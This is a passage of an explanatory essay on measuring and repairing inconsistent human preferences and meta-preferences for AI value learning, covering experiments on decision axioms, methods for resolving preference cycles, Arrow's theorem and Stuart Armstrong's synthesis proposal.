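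In March 2025, Bayle and colleagues ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, using only the rule about options not chosen. 78% selected the rule and 51% selected its opposite, so at least 29% must have selected both. People who broke the rule after selecting it changed their choices to follow it in 21% of cases on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. By the same measure, the rates in the original laboratory experiment were 71% and 17%, so people online still preferred the real rule, but much less strongly.

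Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, concluded that most clear violations were intentional. Their main analysis covered 237 subjects in Bonn and four of the six rules, without independence or the rule about options not chosen. They left out the opposite rules, because absurd alternatives might make the real ones look better, and called each rule a "choice assistant". Everyone reviewed all of their choices, including those that broke nothing. The lotteries also gave people a possible reason to break the rules, as in this test of dominance:

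| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first dominates. Yet someone who takes the first may get nothing and know that the second would have paid €30. A person who dreads that regret might prefer the second.

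In this experiment, 83% of subjects selected dominance, 68% transitivity, 54% consistency and 40% branch independence. Herweg and colleagues called a violation intentional if the person did not want the rule and still broke it at the end. They called it a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and had changed the choices that broke it. About a quarter of the 948 combinations of person and rule fitted either definition, and 70% of those were intentional.

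The visible regret does not seem to explain the contrast with Nielsen and Rehbeck. When another 112 subjects saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, none broke dominance, but violations of the other three rules were still mostly intentional. The method of counting matters more. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had selected the rule. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the share of violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, including from 73% to 43% for transitivity.

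However, their own method leans the other way, towards counting violations as intentional. Someone who declines a rule, breaks it and then changes nothing counts as an intentional violator, whereas people can count as mistaken only if they change a choice. In about 70% of the intentional cases, the person had declined the rule from the start. Declining a rule is weak evidence of rejecting it because, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, people generally dislike having choices made for them, and someone who expects to follow a rule anyway has little reason to hand over the decision. Neither the 79% nor the 70% is a good estimate of how many people accept or reject the axioms.

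### Whether revising a choice reveals a meta-preference

Someone who selects a rule to govern their own choices has expressed at least a mild meta-preference. Revising a choice so that it better fits an axiom may not express one, because the person may just have misread a lottery the first time. Herweg and colleagues review several studies in which people reconsidered earlier choices, without hearing about any axiom, and became more consistent with expected utility theory overall. These people are getting better at expressing their object-level preferences, which doesn't require an opinion about the axioms.

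Others may revise because they think the experimenter wants them to. Benjamin and colleagues accept that any procedure for showing people their inconsistencies carries this risk. Their 1.9% figure shows that students did not change choices just because they could, but being shown a mismatch might itself suggest to them that something is wrong.

A follow-up by Nielsen and Rehbeck, which tested independence online with 500 people, gives more reason for doubt. Of these people, 75% selected the rule and 25% selected its opposite. When people's choices clashed with a rule they had selected, they changed the choices to fit it in 31% of cases, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. Since people revised their choices just as readily to fit a senseless rule, the revisions can't show that they want independence. Subjects who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about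 twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while those above average did each about equally often. This is only a correlation, but it isn't what one would expect if careful thought led people to independence.

The wording and setting probably matter too. In Ohio, 82% of subjects accepted branch independence, compared with 40% in Bonn. The two experiments differed in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed to any one difference, but a system that asked people whether they wanted this rule could get either answer.

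The stakes were also low. Nielsen and Rehbeck paid each subject for one decision out of several dozen, with a top prize of $30, so subjects risked very little money by letting a rule determine their choices. Someone who would let transitivity determine which lottery ticket they get might not let it determine their medical treatment. In one version of the experiment, subjects had to pay $1 to keep a choice for themselves, and slightly more of them selected the rules. But nobody had to pay to follow a rule, so the experiment is weak evidence of how strongly people want to follow one. The sums in the retirement study were much larger but hypothetical.

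The people who kept both the rule and the choice that broke it are the hardest to interpret. Some were probably tired. Subjects left 31% of clashes unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at the last. That difference could be chance, but in the $1 version the figure rose from 33% to 65%. Others may have kept both deliberately. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues that a person can accept a rule in general and still stand by a particular choice that breaks it, as the polite guest does with the cake. A system that enforces the rule on such a person satisfies one of their preferences by overriding another.

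The evidence that people want consistency is strongest for transitivity and for indifference to options not chosen. Many people, though not all, would probably thank a system for pointing out a cycle in their preferences. But a utility function over gambles also requires independence and completeness. The evidence that people want independence is much weaker, and these experiments did not test whether they want completeness. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects had to choose one lottery or the other, so the experiment could not distinguish people who had no preference from people who had one. Benjamin and colleagues assumed completeness from the start. A designer who gives someone a full utility function on this evidence is adding requirements that the person may never have wanted.

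### Moral values and higher levels

People's choices between money lotteries are a poor guide to how they treat their moral and personal values. A lottery is a set of amounts and probabilities, and people lose little by swapping one for another. To be consistent, the smoker whose meta-preferences form a cycle would have to give up one of three views about what kind of person to be. People might hold on to such views more stubbornly than to a choice of lottery, or they might care more about being consistent when the subject is serious. The experiments don't indicate which is more likely.

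These studies also test only rules that apply within one level of preference. The unwilling smoker, who wants to smoke but wishes he didn't want to, may break none of the six rules, and no participant had to say whether a conflict between levels needs fixing.

None of these studies clearly measured a third-level preference. Nielsen and Rehbeck's final stage comes closest, because subjects decided which to give up when a second-level preference for a rule conflicted with a first-level preference for a lottery. That decision might express a general view about when rules should take priority, or it might only show which preference was stronger at that moment. Some subjects had also selected both a rule and its opposite, and could then drop either. Of those who dropped exactly one, 89% dropped the opposite. This is a preference between two second-level preferences, but the subjects had probably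 just noticed a mistake. An experimenter could measure a third-level preference properly by asking people in advance which should take priority when a rule and a choice conflict, and then seeing whether they stand by their answer.

Without such experiments, the evidence on how many levels of preference people have is mostly introspection, and people disagree. Some doubt that anyone has more than two, while others find that they can ask themselves "why?" dozens of times. But a long chain of reasons need not involve many levels. Someone may want to stop smoking so they can live longer, and want to live longer so they can see their grandchildren grow up, and all of those preferences are at the first level. If a system asks such a person for a fourth-level preference, they may well make one up.

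## How an inconsistent set of preferences can be repaired

Suppose a system has measured the strength of each preference held by the smoker with cyclic meta-preferences. The smoker prefers being an abstainer (A) to being a moderate smoker (B) with strength 3, B to being a carefree smoker (C) with strength 2, and C to A with strength 1. The system could discard one of these comparisons, give each option a score so that the scores fit all three comparisons as closely as possible, or treat the cycle as the result of combining several consistent orderings. These repairs can give the smoker different answers.

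### Discarding a comparison

The simplest repair is to discard the weakest preference, C over A. The remaining two, A over B and B over C, imply A over C by transitivity, so the order is A, B, C. This reverses a preference of strength 1. The order C, A, B would reverse B over C, which has strength 2, and the order B, C, A would reverse A over B, which has strength 3.

Without the strengths, the system has no such tiebreaker. For that case, the pseudonymous writer niplav proposed in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* taking the ordering that requires adding and removing the fewest comparisons. For the smoker, three orderings tie because each reverses one comparison. Such ties are common. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* counts the nearest orderings for every possible pattern of comparisons, including patterns with gaps. The average is 2.6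 with three options and 9.4 with five. In a random sample of patterns with seven options, the average was 36, and fewer than 4% of the patterns had a single nearest ordering.

Counting edits also treats adding a preference the person never had as equal to removing one they had. niplav asks which is the larger change, and we can't answer that with mathematics. The strength of a preference isn't obviously the right guide either. The smoker's strongest preference, A over B, might come from guilt they consider irrational, while they might stand by their weak attraction to C.

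*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) uses a ranking of a person's comparisons between options to choose which ones to give up. AGM is a standard theory of how to revise beliefs. The person starts with a consistent ranking of the options and must accept a new preference that conflicts with it. The procedure keeps the new preference and every old comparison that isn't part of the conflict. It then goes through the remaining old comparisons, most important first, and adds back each one that doesn't create a cycle. If two equally important comparisons can't both be added back, it adds neither.

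Suppose the smoker's old ranking was A, B, C and the new preference is for C over A. If the preference for A over B matters more than the preference for B over C, the new ranking is C, A, B. If the preference for B over C matters more, the new ranking is B, C, A. If they matter equally, only the preference for C over A remains.

Haret and Wallner set out four postulates that a reasonable method of revision should satisfy:

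- P1: The result is consistent and contains the new preference. Beyond that, it contains only comparisons between neighbours in the old ranking and whatever follows from them by transitivity. For example, the smoker can't drop A over B and still conclude that C beats B, because that conclusion depended on A over B.
- P2: Comparisons that play no part in the conflict stay.
- P3: Suppose two new preferences arrive. Revising by both at once yields nothing that the person could not get by revising by one and then adding the other.
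- P4: The converse also holds, as long as adding the other preference creates no cycle.

P3 and P4 make a person's choices stable from one revision to the next, but they need a further condition, which Haret and Wallner call coordination. Suppose a person's old ranking is A, B, C, D, and A over B matters most and C over D least. If D over A arrives, the person can keep A over B and B over C, and drops C over D. If C over A arrives as well, the person can no longer keep both A over B and B over C. The person then drops B over C, which lets C over D return, although it matters least. Coordination rules out such cases by requiring that any set of old comparisons that could be kept after the first arrival could still be kept after the second, apart from those the second directly contradicts.

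Under that condition, Haret and Wallner prove that a method satisfies all four postulates exactly when some ranking over comparisons could have produced it. One can therefore infer the ranking from how someone revises their preferences. A smoker who moves from A, B, C to C, A, B acts as if preferring A to B matters more than preferring B to C. As with other behaviour, there are other possible explanations, such as the smoker having forgotten that they preferred B to C.

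This makes precise Sen's idea that people can settle conflicts among their preferences by ranking the preferences. Sen ranked whole orderings, whereas Haret and Wallner rank single comparisons, which is much easier for a person. Five options have 120 possible strict orderings, but any one ordering has only four comparisons between neighbours. Repairing the smoker's preferences requires a third-level preference, because the comparisons are already about what kind of person to be. That third-level preference must also be free of cycles.

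The model also gives whatever arrives last a privilege, and in the smoker's case this matters. Suppose the smoker ranks comparisons by strength, and the system learns two of them first and the third later:

| Arrives last | Old ranking | Old comparison dropped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | C over A | A, B, C |
| B over C | C, A, B | C over A | A, B, C |
| C over A | A, B, C | B over C | C, A, B |

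In the last row, the weakest of the three comparisons is kept, which puts carefree smoking first. Haret and Wallner have in mind cases where the new preference has authority, such as a moral commitment that overrides a private inclination. A system that asks questions one after another has no such reason to favour the latest answer. It could instead accept the comparisons from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. This always gives the ranking A, B, C, whatever the order of the questions.

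### Fitting the nearest scores

Discarding C over A treats one of the smoker's comparisons as worthless and the other two as entirely correct. Another approach is to adjust all three. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, look for scores whose differences match the stated strengths as closely as possible. For the smoker, that means choosing the scores a, b and c that minimise

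(a − b − 3)² + (b − c − 2)² + (c − a − 1)².

When someone has compared every pair and all comparisons count equally, the solution is simple. We add up how much each option wins and loses by, and divide by the number of options:

- a = (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3
- b = (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3
- c = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3

Abstaining comes first, and moderate and carefree smoking tie. Subtracting what the scores imply from what the smoker stated leaves a remainder:

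| Comparison | Stated strength | Implied by the scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 14 | 2 | 12 |

The remainder is purely circular, with each option beating the next by 2. If preferences come from scores, the strengths around any loop add up to zero, because the loop ends at the score where it began. The smoker's strengths add up to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, a sum that Jiang and colleagues call the curl. Dividing this equally among the three comparisons gives the 2 in each. Mathematicians call this split into a consistent part and a circular part a Hodge decomposition. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared strengths add up to the total, 2 + 12 = 14, and the scores explain only a seventh of it.

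Jiang and colleagues therefore treat the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. A small remainder means that the scores capture most of what the person expressed, while a large one means that there may be no reasonable ranking. By that standard, a system should not trust the smoker's scores much, even though the calculation always produces scores.

The remainder can also show where the inconsistency is. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a group of gourmets may disagree in circles about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and again about caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The ranking of the two food groups is then reliable, even though the rankings within them aren't. One person could be like this too, with clear priorities between health and money but inconsistent preferences about which kind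 of smoker to be. If the person hasn't compared some pairs, their preferences can also form a circle through many options even though every fully compared set of three is consistent. Jiang and colleagues call this part of the remainder harmonic, and a system that checks only sets of three will miss it.

Discarding the weakest comparison ranks B above C, but the least-squares scores put them level. The smoker directly prefers B to C by 2. However, B loses to A by 3 and C beats A by 1, which indirectly suggests that C is better than B by 4. With three options, least squares gives the direct evidence twice the weight of the indirect, so B's lead over C is (2 × 2 − 4)/3 = 0. Whether this tie is an improvement depends on whether the smoker's views about abstaining should affect the choice between two ways of smoking.

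The least-squares tie between B and C also depends on the scale used to record the strengths. If the system had recorded the squares of the original strengths (9, 4 and 1), C would rank above B, and if it had recorded their square roots, B would rank above C. Discarding the weakest comparison gives A, B, C on all three scales because it uses only the order of the strengths. Least squares needs the sizes of the numbers to be meaningful too, but a person who says "3" about one preference and "2" about another may mean only that the first is stronger.

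Decision analysts have made a related complaint about scoring methods that businesses use to compare options in pairs. *Optimization Models to Meet the Conditions of Order Preservation* (2024) reports Bana e Costa and Vansnick's argument that scores should preserve both the order of a person's preferences and the order of how strong those preferences are, and that a least-squares method sometimes fails to do this when the comparisons are inconsistent. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* also found cases in which least squares reversed comparisons that were consistent among themselves, although making the fewest edits can do this too. But least squares gives a single set of scores, up to a constant, and a computer can find them quickly. Finding the ordering with the fewest edits is NP-hard, so the time it takes probably grows very rapidly with the number of options.

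Michael Aird, writing up ideas from Justin Shovelain, described the same decomposition more informally. Each point on a map is a possible state of the world, with wealth on one axis and security on the other. An arrow at each point shows which way the person would like to move, and how much. If the arrows have no curl, meaning no circular component, they all point uphill on some landscape whose height is the person's utility. If someone prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, the arrows form a loop, and no landscape fits them. Aird suggested removing the circular component and keeping the uphill one, though he and Shovelain had not implemented this.

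A commenter on the post objected that wanting to move in a circle can be valid. Someone might want the sea when in the city, the mountains when at the sea, and the city when in the mountains. If these preferences are equally strong, removing the curl leaves three equal scores and no reason to travel, although the person wanted the round trip. The commenter thought the repair makes sense when the points are whole histories of the world, because a circular preference among histories is inconsistent. A system therefore needs to know whether a circle describes a route or a set of conflicting destinations before it removes anything. The smoker's circle seems to describe conflicting destinations, unless the smoker enjoys the cycle of quitting and relapsing.

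### Keeping several orderings

A third possibility is that the smoker has no inconsistent preferences at all, only several consistent ones that pull in different directions. Suppose three considerations bear on the choice:

| Consideration | Order | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Health | A, B, C | 2.5 |
| Company | B, C, A | 1.5 |
| Peace of mind | C, A, B | 2 |

For peace of mind, carefree smoking is best because it has no rules, abstaining is second because it has one simple rule, and moderate smoking is worst because it requires constant counting. If we count each consideration as a vote of the given weight on each pair, A beats B by 2.5 + 2 − 1.5 = 3, B beats C by 2.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 2, and C beats A by 1.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 1. These margins equal the strengths we started with.

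On this reading, discarding C over A would remove a preference that two of the three considerations support. A system could instead tell the smoker what they seem to be torn between. But it can't infer the considerations from the strengths alone, because different considerations can produce the same strengths. For example, adding equal weight to any ordering and its reverse changes none of the totals. To tell which considerations are at work, the system needs further evidence, such as the smoker's reasons or a record of how their choices vary.

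In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used repeated choices as evidence, but from language models rather than people. They gave seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, every pair within each of four sets of 50 items. Depending on the set, the models picked the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger US city or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings, with random labels, and the models answered repeatedly.

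Circular answers are usually explained as one ranking plus random noise. If so, a model that picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time should pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. In nearly all cases, violations of this rule were more common than noise could explain, and the circularity persisted when wording and order were held fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

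Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five orderings, drawn at random with fixed probabilities, plus some noise. They measured the effective number of orderings, giving less weight to those rarely used. On the sacrifice question, this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. In most cases the mixture predicted answers on pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on sacrifices and half-lives.

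For comparison, the same model was also fitted to human answers about whom to sacrifice. It assigned 59% of the weight to an ordering that protected the vulnerable, such as children and pregnant women, 26% to one that protected doctors, executives and others of high status, and 15% to a third. However, these answers came from many people, so they show that people disagree with each other, not that any one person holds several orderings.

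The evidence that the models' circles come from several orderings is suggestive but incomplete. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit found only one ordering, even though the earlier test had ruled out one ordering plus noise, so something else must cause the circles there. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated across comparisons can look like a mixture, and that they have no independent check on the orderings they found. In tests on artificial data, their method worked well with up to four orderings but less well with five, and several of their estimates are close to five.

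An ordering can also be a mistake. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. A system that preserved every ordering it found in a person would preserve their confusions along with their values. The statistics don't distinguish the two, though the person might be able to do so by disowning some of the orderings.

Keeping everything can also require exponentially many orderings. Suppose a person has k separate three-way cycles, stacked so that everything in one cycle beats everything in the next. Each cycle contains three comparisons, and a consistent ordering can keep at most two of them. There are 3ᵏ ways to pick one comparison from each cycle, and a single ordering can preserve at most 2ᵏ of these selections. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* proves that preserving every selection in at least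 one ordering takes at least (3/2)ᵏ orderings, which is at least 58 for ten cycles and more than 3,000 for twenty.

### Arrow's theorem within one person

At some point the system may have to act, and then it has to combine the smoker's orderings into one. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem limits how it can do this. The theorem is about combining the preferences of different people, but its proof works just as well if the "voters" are considerations within one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions, which for one person become:

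- Unrestricted domain: the method works whatever orderings the considerations supply.
- Ordering: the result is always a complete ranking without cycles, perhaps with ties.
- Unanimity: if every consideration puts X above Y, so does the result.
- Non-dictatorship: no single consideration always gets its way.
- Independence: the result's ranking of X and Y depends only on how the considerations rank X and Y.

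With three or more options and at least two considerations, no method satisfies all five. The smoker's case partly shows why. If health, company and peace of mind have equal votes, each pair splits two to one, and following the majority produces the original cycle. Calling every such split a tie doesn't help. If peace of mind changed to B, C, A, the same order as company, A would tie with both B and C even though all three considerations put B above C, so the result would not be an ordering.

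Arrow's reason for the first condition was that we may have to choose a method before we know the preferences. The designer of a value learner is in that position with respect to its users, so his reason still applies even though each user has only one actual set of considerations.

Non-dictatorship is easier to give up within a person than in a society. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) applies Arrow's theorem to a person whose preferences arise from many patterns of social approval and disapproval. A dictator is then a single pattern that settles the person's choice in every situation. This would be odd for most people, who draw on several identities at once, but it violates nobody's rights. The recovering alcoholic who wants an absolute rule against drinking is asking for such a dictator.

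The least-squares scores break independence, since the smoker's views about A affected the ranking of B and C. Any repair of the cycle breaks a similar condition. For example, if A and C were the only options, the stated preference for C would stand, and the order A, B, C reverses it only because B is also an option.

Information about the strength of preferences makes it possible to avoid Arrow's impossibility result by relaxing his independence condition. That condition requires the same verdict on two options whenever the considerations rank them the same way, even if one consideration's preference between them has become ten times as strong. Suppose instead that each consideration scores every option on a common scale, and the system adds up the scores. The sums always form an ordering and respect unanimity, and no consideration has to be a dictator. The verdict on A and B still depends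 only on their scores, but it now takes into account how far apart those scores are.

The scores must share a common scale, because multiplying all the health scores by ten would leave the ranking by health unchanged but could reverse the overall ranking. Arrow excluded strengths of preference because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's. According to *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), Sen showed that even limited comparisons between people, such as who gains more from a change, make further methods possible. Comparisons within one person look easier, since the same smoker feels the pull of both health and company. Aird also raises this possibility but leaves it open. Even so, deciding how much company is worth a given amount of health is a judgement about how to weigh one's preferences. That judgement is a meta-preference, and Armstrong's synthesis relies on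 weights of this kind.

Adding scores also can't explain the smoker's original answers. If the smoker decided that way, the differences between options would sum to zero around the loop, however the considerations were weighted, but the smoker's sum to 6. Either the smoker doesn't combine considerations by adding scores, or the system has measured the strengths badly. Adding scores would therefore be a new way of deciding for this smoker, and the system would need to find out how each option scores on each consideration, which the three comparisons don't reveal.

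### Choosing the repair

For some decisions the choice of repair makes no difference. Discarding the weakest comparison, fitting scores and accepting C over A as the latest judgement all put abstaining above moderate smoking. But if the smoker tries to abstain and can't, the system needs to know whether moderate or carefree smoking is the better fallback, and here the methods disagree. Discarding the weakest comparison favours moderate smoking, fitting scores favours neither, and accepting C over A favours carefree smoking.

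The smoker can use mathematics to work out what each method gives up, but not which loss is worst. Arrow called his conditions "value judgments". In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) start from the same difficulty, that no method of combining rankings has every desirable property, so we need a way to choose among methods. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (2025) reports that even specialists in voting have not agreed on a best procedure. It takes up a problem posed by Hannu Nurmi, how to choose a voting rule from the voters' own preferences about the properties that rules should have.

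A value learner could put the same question to one person, asking the smoker whether the latest answer should take priority, whether views about abstaining should affect the choice between two ways of smoking, and whether any consideration should be absolute. The answers would be meta-preferences about how to combine preferences, and the value learner could use them to choose a repair that the smoker has some reason to accept. Most people have probably never thought about such questions, so the wording could easily influence their answers. Those answers might also form a cycle, which would also need repair.

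## Armstrong's proposal: weighing preferences by how far they are endorsed

A value learner that asks people how to combine their preferences may get no answer, or a circular one. Stuart Armstrong proposes starting with a fixed method that always gives a result, and changing it wherever the person has meta-preferences that apply. He set out the mathematics in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018). A year later he expanded the proposal into a research agenda for synthesis, his name for building one utility function from a person's conflicting preferences. It is the fullest attempt in alignment research to specify how a meta-preference should affect the preferences it is about.

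### Weights and endorsements

The 2018 version distinguishes rewards from values. A reward R gives each possible future a number, for example according to how much bacon the person gets to eat. A value v is any statement the person might agree to, such as "I like eating bacon" or "short-term pleasures matter less". The system estimates two things about each value:

- The weight w(v), from 0 to 100, is how strongly the person holds it.
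- The endorsement θ(v, x), from −1 to 1, is how far v approves or disapproves of x, which can be a reward or another value.

No value can endorse or disown itself, so θ(v, v) = 0. Values that are only about rewards are object-level, while values about other values are meta-preferences.

The system calculates how much a reward should count by multiplying each value's weight by its endorsement of that reward and adding up the results. Armstrong's example is someone who loves bacon and wants to stay slim. If the two values have weights of 40 and 60, and each fully endorses its own reward, the combined reward is 40 × bacon + 60 × slimness. The system then looks for the course of action with the highest combined reward.

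This simple rule mishandles people who disown a reward. "I want to be fat" endorses the opposite of the slimness reward. "I don't want to care about my weight" endorses neither the reward nor its opposite, and disowns both. Armstrong therefore treats R and −R as separate rewards and stops the total for either from falling below zero:

U = Σ_R max(0, Σ_v w(v) θ(v, R)) × R

Suppose a smoker's craving has weight 40 and endorses S, the reward for smoking. The result depends on what other value the smoker holds:

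| Other value, with weight 60 | Total for S | Total for −S | Combined reward | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | 0 | 40S | supplies cigarettes |
| "I want to be a non-smoker" (endorses −S) | 40 | 60 | −20S | discourages smoking |
| "I don't want to care about cigarettes" (disowns S and −S) | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |

These three results match the contented smoker, the compulsive smoker and the pure habit, which Armstrong and Mindermann could not tell apart by behaviour. *Learning (meta-)preferences* treated a craving as a bias whenever the smoker disowned it. Here, disowning the craving removes the reason to supply cigarettes but doesn't give the system a reason to help the smoker quit. That seems right, since someone can be tired of a craving without wanting anyone to intervene.

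People also have no settled view on many questions. Armstrong imagines someone who has never thought about liposuction. They would oppose it if it were first described as a way for lazy people to cheat, and favour it if it were first described as a way for efficient people to optimise. The system therefore replaces a value's present weight with its expected future weight. It averages over futures in which the person forms an opinion without undue influence from the system, and discounts each day by a factor of 0.999. The result depends heavily on which futures qualify, and Armstrong left that definition open.

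Averaging over the future can also give a low weight to the wish that a person most wants others to take seriously. Armstrong describes a dieter who is proud of their self-discipline but will soon give up and accept their weaknesses. The system predicts this and gives the wish to be slim a low weight, which he presents as an advantage. But suppose a smoker's wish to quit has weight 60 now and will drop permanently to 10 after 90 days of failure. Its discounted average is about 14, so a steady craving of 40 outweighs it, and the system would not help the smoker quit even if they had asked for help because they expected to give up.

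### Values that judge each other

When values judge other values, each one's final weight may depend on all the rest. Armstrong's method puts the values in some order and processes them one at a time. The first keeps its weight. Each later value starts with its own weight, and the system adds the endorsements of the values already processed, multiplied by their adjusted weights. If the total is negative, it becomes zero:

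W(vᵢ) = max(0, w(vᵢ) + Σ_{j<i} W(vⱼ) θ(vⱼ, vᵢ))

No order is special, so the system repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. Suppose preference M, "I should trust my mind over my body", has weight 0.6, and preference B, "I should trust my body over my mind", has weight 0.5. Each fully disowns the other.

| Order | Final weight of M | Final weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| M, then B | 0.6 | max(0, 0.5 − 0.6) = 0 |
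| B, then M | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Averaging avoids a winner-takes-all result. If we instead looked for weights that further mutual adjustment would not change, M would keep its full 0.6 and B would get nothing. Small changes in the original weights also change the averages only slightly, so the method satisfies the continuity condition. With many values there are too many orders to check (twenty values have about 2.4 quintillion), but a random sample would give a good estimate.

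However, a single critic can never remove more than half of a value's weight, because the value comes before that critic in half of the orders. Suppose a smoker's wish to quit, with weight 60, fully disowns the value "I like smoking", which has weight 40. That value still keeps a weight of 20. If the same wish disowned the reward for smoking instead, the earlier formula would cancel the reward completely. A person who says "I don't want to want cigarettes" could mean either, so the system would have to guess.

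Approval causes the opposite problem. Suppose ten values have weight 1 and all fully endorse one another. In any order, the first gets 1, the second gets 2, the third gets 4, and so on up to 512. Averaged over all orders, each value gets about 102, roughly a hundred times the weight the person gives it. An ideology whose principles all support one another could therefore dominate the result. In 2019 Armstrong wrote that any method that gives meta-preferences more control should not artificially boost some preferences through feedback, but this method does.

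### From partial preferences to a utility function

The 2019 agenda begins with how a system could find a person's preferences. Behaviour can't reveal them without further assumptions, so Armstrong assumes that they lie in the mental models people use to think about the world. A partial preference is a comparison within one of these models between two situations that differ in one respect. In *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute interview about the agenda, he gives the example of preferring to see a film with a friend. The model contains the film, the person and the friend, and leaves out nearly everything else.

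The system has to know what a person's internal states stand for to read such models, which was the difficulty with the poker player Alice. Armstrong proposes testing each interpretation by its predictions. If a pattern of brain activity supposedly means hunger but occurs only when the person is having sex, the interpretation is wrong. This test might separate Alice's thoughts about her cards from her thoughts about Bob's manner, since the two would vary with different things. But it requires much better access to the brain than anyone has now, or a reliable substitute such as honest answers.

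People aren't thinking about most of their partial preferences at any given moment, so the system has to ask about them. Armstrong limits the system to "one-step hypotheticals", which are short questions about imagined situations, asked without leading the person through a long argument. He sets this limit because a long enough conversation could create almost any preference. For the same reason, the system can't simply obey a meta-preference such as "if a long theory convinces me, I want to believe it".

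Even the answer to a short question can be misleading about someone's preferences. *Simple and composite partial preferences* considers whether a valuable relic from Notre-Dame would be worth a human life. To answer, Armstrong had to estimate how much the relic would add to people's enjoyment of the cathedral and compare that with the value of the rest of a life. His answer combined many simple preferences with a meta-preference about which comparisons were relevant, so he didn't count it as a single partial preference. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* describes someone who wants apples today, will want oranges tomorrow, and wrongly expects to want apples again. Asking them only today would give the wrong answer about tomorrow, which is a good argument for asking over a longer period.

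Once the system has the partial preferences, it groups similar ones and extends them to new situations. Grouping also corrects a weakness of the 2018 version, which counted every statement a person might agree to. That version might have counted someone's love of bacon ten times if they could express it in ten ways.

The system then needs to put the preferences on a common scale. Armstrong's method gives the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0, and then multiplies the scores by the preference's weight. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had found no method with all the properties he wanted. This one breaks the condition about options not chosen. Suppose a smoker's preference about health has weight 6 and their preference about company has weight 5:

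| Outcome | Health before scaling | Company before scaling | Total if only the first two are possible | Total if all three are possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | 10 | 0 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Carefree smoking | 0 | 10 | −6 + 5 = −1 | 4.5 + 5 = 9.5 |
| Serious illness | −100 | 5 | | −10.5 + 0 = −10.5 |

If the only possible outcomes are abstaining and smoking, abstaining ranks higher. Adding an illness that nobody would choose widens the health scale, so the difference between abstaining and smoking becomes small by comparison and smoking ranks higher. The result therefore depends on which outcomes the system counts as possible.

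By default, the system adds preferences about the world together, because people can usually compromise between them. Armstrong thinks preferences about what kind of person to be are more fragile, so he suggests combining them with a smooth minimum, an average that gives most of its weight to whichever preference is least satisfied. Suppose someone wants to be both a loyal friend and a good parent. Scores of 9 and 1 have the same sum as scores of 5 and 5, but their smooth minimum is about 1 rather than 5, so the system would not sacrifice the friendship to make the person an even better parent. The smoker's preferences about being an abstainer, a moderate smoker or a carefree one probably also belong in this group.

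### How meta-preferences change the result

In the 2019 agenda, each meta-preference refers only to preferences below it, and the system works from the highest level down. Suppose a smoker's craving has weight 40, the wish to be rid of it has weight 35, and a third-level preference for long-term plans to count for more has weight 15. The system first raises the wish to 50, which is enough to cancel the craving. If it had started at the bottom, the wish would have reduced the craving to 5 before it was strengthened.

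This fixed order means that a meta-preference against another preference always comes before it, so a strong enough meta-preference can remove that preference completely instead of halving it. The order can't handle M and B, because each would have to be above the other. Armstrong left such cases unsolved, along with preferences that refer to themselves.

Armstrong tried the procedure on an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. Its preference for putting an object in the right bin has weight 20 for a cube and 17 for an egg. A meta-preference for treating the two alike, with weight 1, changes these weights to 19 and 18. Another meta-preference, with weight 2, is against any preference unrelated to the bins. It removes the robot's two such preferences, which have weights 2 and 1.

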